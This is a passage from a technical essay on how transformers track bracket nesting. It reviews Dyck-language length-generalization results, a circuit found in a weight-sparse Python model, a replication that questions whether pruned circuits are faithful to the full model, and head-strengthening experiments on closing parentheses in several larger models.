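The failure on bounded depth does not refute the theorem of Huang and colleagues, which guarantees success only after training on long enough strings. Thirty-two pairs may have been too few. There may be no general way to calculate a sufficient length. *Length Generalization Bounds for Transformers* (2026) proves that no algorithm can do so from program size for C-RASP programs with two levels of counting. An earlier study had found a usable bound for a restricted class of these programs, but the 2026 paper shows that bounded Dyck languages lie outside that class. The failure does count against using C-RASP to predict what ordinary training will achieve at a given length.

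It also seems to contradict Yao and colleagues, whose transformers stayed near-perfect on Dyck-(8,10) beyond the training lengths. But their test only doubled the length, while the 2026 test multiplied it by eight, and none of its nine position encodings was the scalar that had worked for them. The scoring differed even more. In the 2026 test, a string of 256 pairs has 513 scored positions, and passing requires about 99.98 per cent accuracy at each one if errors are independent, so a model could predict closing brackets almost perfectly and still fail.

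Training may also have been too short. The models in the 2026 length test were trained for 1,120 optimization steps, while Friedman and colleagues trained theirs for 100,000. If models learn to generalize to new structures late in training, they might also learn to generalize to new lengths late, although nobody has shown this for brackets.

None of this explains why one model succeeded on Dyck-1 without a depth limit while no model succeeded with a limit. The scoring may have contributed. A random string without a limit returns to depth 0 only about three times on average, whatever its length, so a network rarely has to distinguish depth 0 from depth 1. A string of 512 brackets with a limit of 4 is at depth 0 about 43 times and at depth 4 about as often, and the set of legal tokens changes each time.

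With a depth limit, a network could also often work out the current depth from recent brackets alone. For example, if the depth rises by 4 over some stretch of a Dyck-(1,4) string, it must have gone from 0 to 4, whatever came before. This shortcut would nearly always succeed on short strings, but a long string is more likely to contain a stretch where the recent brackets leave the depth uncertain. Without a limit, the network has to count from the beginning. Altabaa and colleagues did not examine the attention or internal vectors of their bracket models, so it is unknown whether any of the models used such a shortcut.

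## Do language models trained on code use these mechanisms?

Dyck strings contain only brackets, whereas most tokens in code are names, numbers and punctuation, and a bracket inside a comment doesn't have to match anything. A model trained on code also has thousands of other patterns to learn, so it could use a rough method that works on typical programs. There is fairly good evidence that one small model trained on Python averages its opening brackets, much as the hand-built networks do in their first layer. In larger models, researchers have found attention heads that favour the right number of closing parentheses, but they have not traced how those heads get the number.

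### A model with most of its weights removed

In an ordinary transformer, nearly every neuron connects to every entry of the residual stream, which makes dependencies hard to trace. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025), in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, removed most of these connections by keeping only the largest weights in each matrix after each training step and setting the rest to zero. In their sparsest models, about one weight in 1,000 is nonzero. Most of the models have eight layers, a residual stream of 2,048 entries, or channels, and no positional encoding.

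They then wrote 20 small tasks about Python code, each a choice between two next tokens. For each task, a pruning algorithm searched for the smallest circuit, meaning the smallest set of components that could still do the task. The algorithm fixed every component outside the circuit at its average value over the training data. The circuit had to reach a loss of 0.15, which corresponds to a probability of about 0.86 for the right token. At any given loss, these circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in an ordinary (dense) model that predicted code equally well.

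In the bracket task, the model has to close a list. After `values = [5, 3` the right token is `]`, and after `values = [[5, 3` it is `]]`, which is a single token in this model's vocabulary.

### How the circuit chooses between `]` and `]]`

The circuit works in three steps:

1. The embedding of `[` writes to three channels of the residual stream. A head in layer 2 adds these channels together to form its value, which therefore marks every `[`.
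2. The head's queries are close to zero and its keys are constant, so its attention is uniform. It averages the marks over the context and writes the result to channel 1249, which Gao and colleagues interpret as the list depth.
3. A head in layer 4 uses channel 1249 as its query. If the value is high enough, the head writes to another channel, which makes the model predict `]]`.

The layer-4 head gets its threshold from an attention sink, a learned constant b in the denominator of the softmax:

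a_j = exp(s_j) / (exp(b) + Σ_l exp(s_l))

With a sink, the attention weights on the tokens can add up to much less than 1. If the sink has score b and all n tokens have score s, the tokens together get n e^s / (e^b + n e^s), which climbs from nearly 0 to nearly 1 as s passes b − ln n. Suppose the score is 100 times the stored average, b is 17.3 and the context has ten tokens. The tokens then get 0.7 per cent of the attention if there is one opening bracket (an average of 0.1) and 99.3 per cent if there are two (an average of 0.2). In the hand-built networks, a feed-forward layer does threshold tests like this one.

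This description leaves out parts of the real model. Layer 3 also writes to channel 1249, in a pattern that closely follows layer 2's. Gao and colleagues removed that contribution and scaled up layer 2's to compensate. To test whether the two were redundant, they replaced layer 3's contribution with a linear function of layer 2's. This raised the model's loss on ordinary code by 0.0007 nats per token, compared with 0.004 when they deleted the contribution. Layer 3's contribution therefore mostly, but not entirely, duplicates layer 2's.

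The circuit is also less isolated than it looks in its diagram. Its six channels have 283 connections to the rest of the network, and the parts omitted from layers 3 and 7 have another 1,217. Gao and colleagues say they are "reasonably confident" in the three steps, but only for the kind of prompt in their task.

### Does the circuit subtract closing brackets?

The hand-built first layer averages +1 for each opening bracket and −1 for each closing one. The published circuit, as described, marks `[` but gives no negative value to `]` or `]]`. Channel 1249 would then hold the number of opening brackets so far divided by the number of tokens, which stops tracking depth as soon as a list closes.

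| Context | Opening brackets | Opening minus closing | Right token |
|---|---|---|---|
| `[5, 3` | 1 | 1 | `]` |
| `[[5, 3` | 2 | 2 | `]]` |
| a comment containing `[`, then `[5, 3` | 2 | 2 | `]` |
| `[7]` on an earlier line, then `[5, 3` | 2 | 1 | `]` |

Only the last row separates the two methods, and the paper reports no such test. It warns specifically about *unmatched* brackets before the list, which could mean that matched ones cancel. It also mentions a node in this task that takes three distinct values, for positions outside a list, inside a flat list and inside a nested one. But a position before the first list is also outside a list, so a count of opening brackets would give three values too.

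Pruning makes the question harder to settle. If the task can be done without subtraction, pruning favors removing any components that subtract, even if the full model relies on them elsewhere. The circuit is good evidence that the model counts opening brackets, but not that it computes depth.

Nothing in the circuit removes the division by length either. The Python model normalizes its residual stream but, unlike the depth-matching network, doesn't mask out unrelated information first.

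### Two failures that follow from averaging

If the model averages marks over the whole context, an extra `[` anywhere before the list should push it towards `]]`. Gao and colleagues put the comment `# Don't get distracted: [` above the flat list `values = [5, 3, 11, 3, 12`, and the model closed the list with `]]`. They give only this example and no success rate. The attack shows that the model's count includes brackets that Python ignores, but not whether the model subtracts closing brackets. A network that did would make the same mistake, because the bracket in the comment never closes.

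Averaging should also cause mistakes on long lists. Two opening brackets in 40 tokens give an average of 0.05, the same as one opening bracket in 20 tokens, so no fixed threshold can be right for both. Gao and colleagues tested the full, unpruned model on nested lists of up to about 70 elements. As the lists grew, the value in channel 1249 fell from roughly 0.28 to 0.10 and the probability of `]]` fell from around 0.8 to around 0.2, until the model predicted `]` instead.

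The value fell more slowly than an average over the list alone, which would shrink more than tenfold as the list grew from 5 to 70 elements. The average probably also included other tokens, such as earlier code, or the layer-2 head may have a sink of its own.

This is a stronger test than the accuracy of the pruned circuit, because Gao and colleagues predicted the failure from the circuit and then found it in the full model. A further test would be to raise channel 1249 on a long list to the value it has on short lists, and check whether the model goes back to predicting `]]`. Without that intervention, the evidence shows only that the channel and the mistake are closely correlated.

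Long lists also misled dense models of similar ability, according to a later version of the paper, which gives no figures for them. The weakness therefore probably doesn't come from removing weights. This doesn't show that the dense models contain the same circuit, because a head that looked for the nearest unmatched bracket could also fail on long lists if its attention were diluted.

### Can a pruned circuit misrepresent the model?

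A replication from February 2026 raised doubts about whether such circuits describe the models they come from. It used sparse models trained on short stories instead of code. It mostly confirmed that sparse models have smaller circuits, although on one of its three tasks only two of the sparse models had smaller circuits than the dense one. It also gave four kinds of evidence that pruning can produce a circuit the full model doesn't use.

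A small circuit with a low loss is weak evidence that the model had a mechanism for the task before pruning, because pruning also found a small, accurate circuit for a nonsense task. The ordinary task is to choose "he" or "she" after a sentence opening such as "when Leo ran,". In the nonsense version, the right answer was "is" for male names and "when" for female ones. Pruning still found a circuit of about 30 nodes that was right more than 95 per cent of the time. The circuit for the ordinary task had about 10 nodes.

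Some nodes also played different roles in pruned circuits than in the full model. One node had negative values on female names in a pruned circuit but positive values on male names in the full model.

Pruned circuits could also generalize differently from the full model. In another task, the model had to choose "him" or "her" to refer to the first of two people. The pruning data always paired a man with a woman, so a circuit could succeed by picking the opposite of the second person's gender. The full model was right on 81 per cent of prompts where both people had the same gender, so it wasn't mainly using that shortcut. But many of the circuits from 77 successful pruning runs got almost all of these prompts wrong.

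In the remaining finding, the most relevant to brackets, one head attended sharply from the last token to the name in the full model but uniformly in the pruned circuit. The pruned head worked only because its values were large at names and small everywhere else. The bracket circuit has the same form, with uniform attention and a value that marks a single token. Gao and colleagues don't make clear whether they measured the near-zero queries before or after pruning, so the uniform attention could in principle be an artefact of pruning here too. The long-list failure counts against this, because it occurred in the full model. But a long list would also dilute the output of a head with somewhat uneven attention, so the failure doesn't show that the attention is exactly uniform.

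The replication set removed components to zero instead of their averages because this gave smaller circuits, but it notes that averages might have given more faithful circuits. It also didn't examine the bracket task.

Gao and colleagues had anticipated part of the objection. They acknowledged that the circuits are not fully faithful by the strictest standard, under which replacing an irrelevant component with any value it normally takes should make no difference. They argued that averaging was still unlikely to make a model look more interpretable than it is, because disturbing a network should usually harm it. They also showed that deleting the circuits' nodes from the full model badly damaged its performance on the tasks. The nonsense task weakens the argument about averaging, because the disturbance helped in that case. The deletion test still shows that the nodes matter, but not that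 they play the roles they have in the circuit.

In the discussion of the replication, one reader compared pruning to searching a heap of scrap metal until a usable screw turns up, which wouldn't prove that real screws have no purpose. That is fair, but interpretability researchers still can't tell from the pruned circuit alone whether the model was using that circuit before pruning.

### What single weights add

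One way around the problem is to remove a single weight at a time and leave the rest of the model intact. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026) did this for weights in the feed-forward layers in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*. For each weight, they recorded where removing it changed the predictions and had a language model write a short Python function to describe those places. They then restored the weight only where the function returned true. If the description is good, this should recover most of the lost performance, and restoring the weight everywhere else should recover little.

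On text not used to write the descriptions, 15 per cent of the sampled nonzero weights in Gao and colleagues' model passed reliably, compared with 9.6 per cent in the replication's sparse story model, 1.5 per cent in its dense counterpart, and 0.4 per cent in Pythia-70m, a small general language model. So the advantage of sparse models doesn't depend on the disputed pruning method.

It provides little evidence about bracket counting, though. Most of the descriptions test a single token, such as whether it is a digit, and none tracks anything across the prompt. For one weight in the circuit that closes quoted strings, the best description that used only the current token scored −0.98, where 0.75 is a pass and 1 is perfect. When the function could also check up to eight earlier tokens, the score rose to 0.83. Nesting depth can depend on a bracket hundreds of tokens back, so this method would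 probably class a weight that responds to depth as uninterpretable. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim also point out that they describe when a weight matters, not what it computes. The counting and thresholding in the bracket circuit happen in attention heads, outside the layers they sampled.

### Closing parentheses in larger models

*Failure by Interference* (Rai, Moran and colleagues, 2025) studied seven dense models with 124 million to 7 billion parameters. Each prompt was a comment followed by an unfinished line of Python, such as `print(str(str(454`, which needs `)))`. The models' vocabularies have separate tokens for one, two, three and four closing parentheses, so each model had to choose the right token in a single step.

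With one or two parentheses, every model was right at least 99 per cent of the time. The error rates for three and four were:

| Model | Three parentheses | Four parentheses |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 51% | 100% |
| GPT-2 Medium | 7% | 100% |
| GPT-2 Large | 12% | 100% |
| GPT-2 XL | 100% | 100% |
| Llama2-7b | 0% | 99% |
| CodeLlama-7b | 2% | 13% |
| Pythia-6.9b | 0% | 17% |

These models date from 2019 to 2023, so the figures don't show what current models can do. Model size alone doesn't explain the figures, since the largest GPT-2 model did worst on three parentheses.

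Rai and colleagues looked for the source of the errors by measuring what each attention head and feed-forward neuron adds directly to the scores of the four closing tokens. They counted a component as right on a prompt if it gave the correct token the highest score of the four. They classed a component as part of a "sound" mechanism if it was right at least 70 per cent of the time on two or more of the four tasks, and as part of a "faulty" one otherwise.

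These categories are cruder than they sound. A head that always favours `)` is right whenever one parenthesis is needed and wrong otherwise, so it counts as "faulty", even though it may just reflect how common `)` is in code.

Each model had between one and seven sound heads. The best head, in layer 30 of CodeLlama, was right almost every time on all four tasks, while the full model averaged 96 per cent. No neuron was accurate on more than two tasks. A neuron adds a fixed vector multiplied by a number that depends on the input, so it can raise the scores of one group of tokens when the number is positive and another group when it is negative. One CodeLlama neuron raises the score of `)` when the number is negative and `))))` when it is positive, but it can't raise `))))` without also raising `)))`.

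Rai and colleagues then multiplied the outputs of the most reliable heads by a constant between 1.1 and 2. Strengthening ten heads raised GPT-2 XL's accuracy from 0 to about 100 per cent on both three and four parentheses. With up to 60 heads strengthened, every model reached about 100 per cent on all four tasks, except GPT-2 Small on four parentheses. Accuracy on one and two parentheses stayed almost perfect, so the change can't simply have made longer tokens more likely on every task. The heads must already have carried information about how many parentheses were needed, but other components had outweighed it.

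The effect on general coding was small. On HumanEval, a set of programming problems, strengthening 20 heads raised Llama2's score from 11.6 to 17.1 per cent. It changed the scores of CodeLlama and Pythia by about 0.6 points, in opposite directions.

### Where do the reliable heads get the number?

Rai and colleagues looked only at direct contributions to the output from the last position, so their method misses any earlier component that counts parentheses and passes the result to a later head. Such components clearly matter, because when they strengthened ten reliable heads in GPT-2 Medium along with five that work at earlier positions, accuracy on four parentheses dropped from about 100 per cent to 4 per cent.

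A depth-matching head would attend to the stack top, which in `print(str(str(454` is the last `(`. In the attention maps, CodeLlama's best head instead attends mostly to `print`, at the outer end of the nesting. Under causal masking, the vector at `print` is the same whether the line needs one closing parenthesis or four. The number of parentheses needed must therefore reach the output through how strongly the head attends to `print`, or through the smaller amounts of attention it gives to other tokens. If the strength of attention to `print` carries this number, the head works a little like the layer-4 head in the Python model, whose query already contains the count.

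The prompts also allow simpler methods than tracking depth. None of them contains a closing parenthesis before the answer, so depth equals the number of opening ones. Depth is also one more than the number of times `str` appears, and each extra level lengthens the prompt by the same amount. A head that responded only to length could be right every time. Rai and colleagues acknowledge that synthetic data may have exaggerated the benefit of strengthening heads. Varied code would be a better test of what the heads respond to.

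### What the tasks leave out

A model can solve both bracket tasks by counting, as in Dyck-1, without remembering a bracket's type. The Python circuit handles square brackets at depths 1 and 2, and the parenthesis prompts have a maximum depth of 4. Neither result therefore shows how a model trained on code chooses between `)`, `]` and `}`.

The circuit that closes quoted strings comes closer to retrieving a type. In its first layer, one channel marks an opening quote of either kind, and another is positive for double quotes and negative for single ones. A head in layer 10 uses the mark as its key and the sign as its value, so it finds the opening quote and copies its type. This resembles the second half of depth matching, but quotes don't nest, and the key doesn't encode depth. Gao and colleagues also mention attention keys that grow steadily through the context and so favour recent tokens,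 like the recency term in the hand-built head. They don't report a circuit that combines type, depth and recency.

Another of the paper's 20 tasks would be a good place to look for these mechanisms. The model must predict `:` or `,` depending on whether the code is inside a dictionary or a list, so it needs the type of the enclosing bracket. The paper doesn't explain that circuit, but its weights are public.

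A stricter test would use pairs of prompts like these:

| Prompt | Brackets still open | Next closing bracket |
|---|---|---|
| `f([g(1), 2` | `( [` | `]` |
| `[f(g(1), 2` | `[ (` | `)` |

Both prompts have a depth of 2 and the same number of each kind of bracket. They also end in the same six tokens, if each name, number and symbol is one token. The latest opening bracket in both is the one after `g`, which is already closed. A model that counts brackets, or copies the type of the latest opening bracket, would give the same answer to both.
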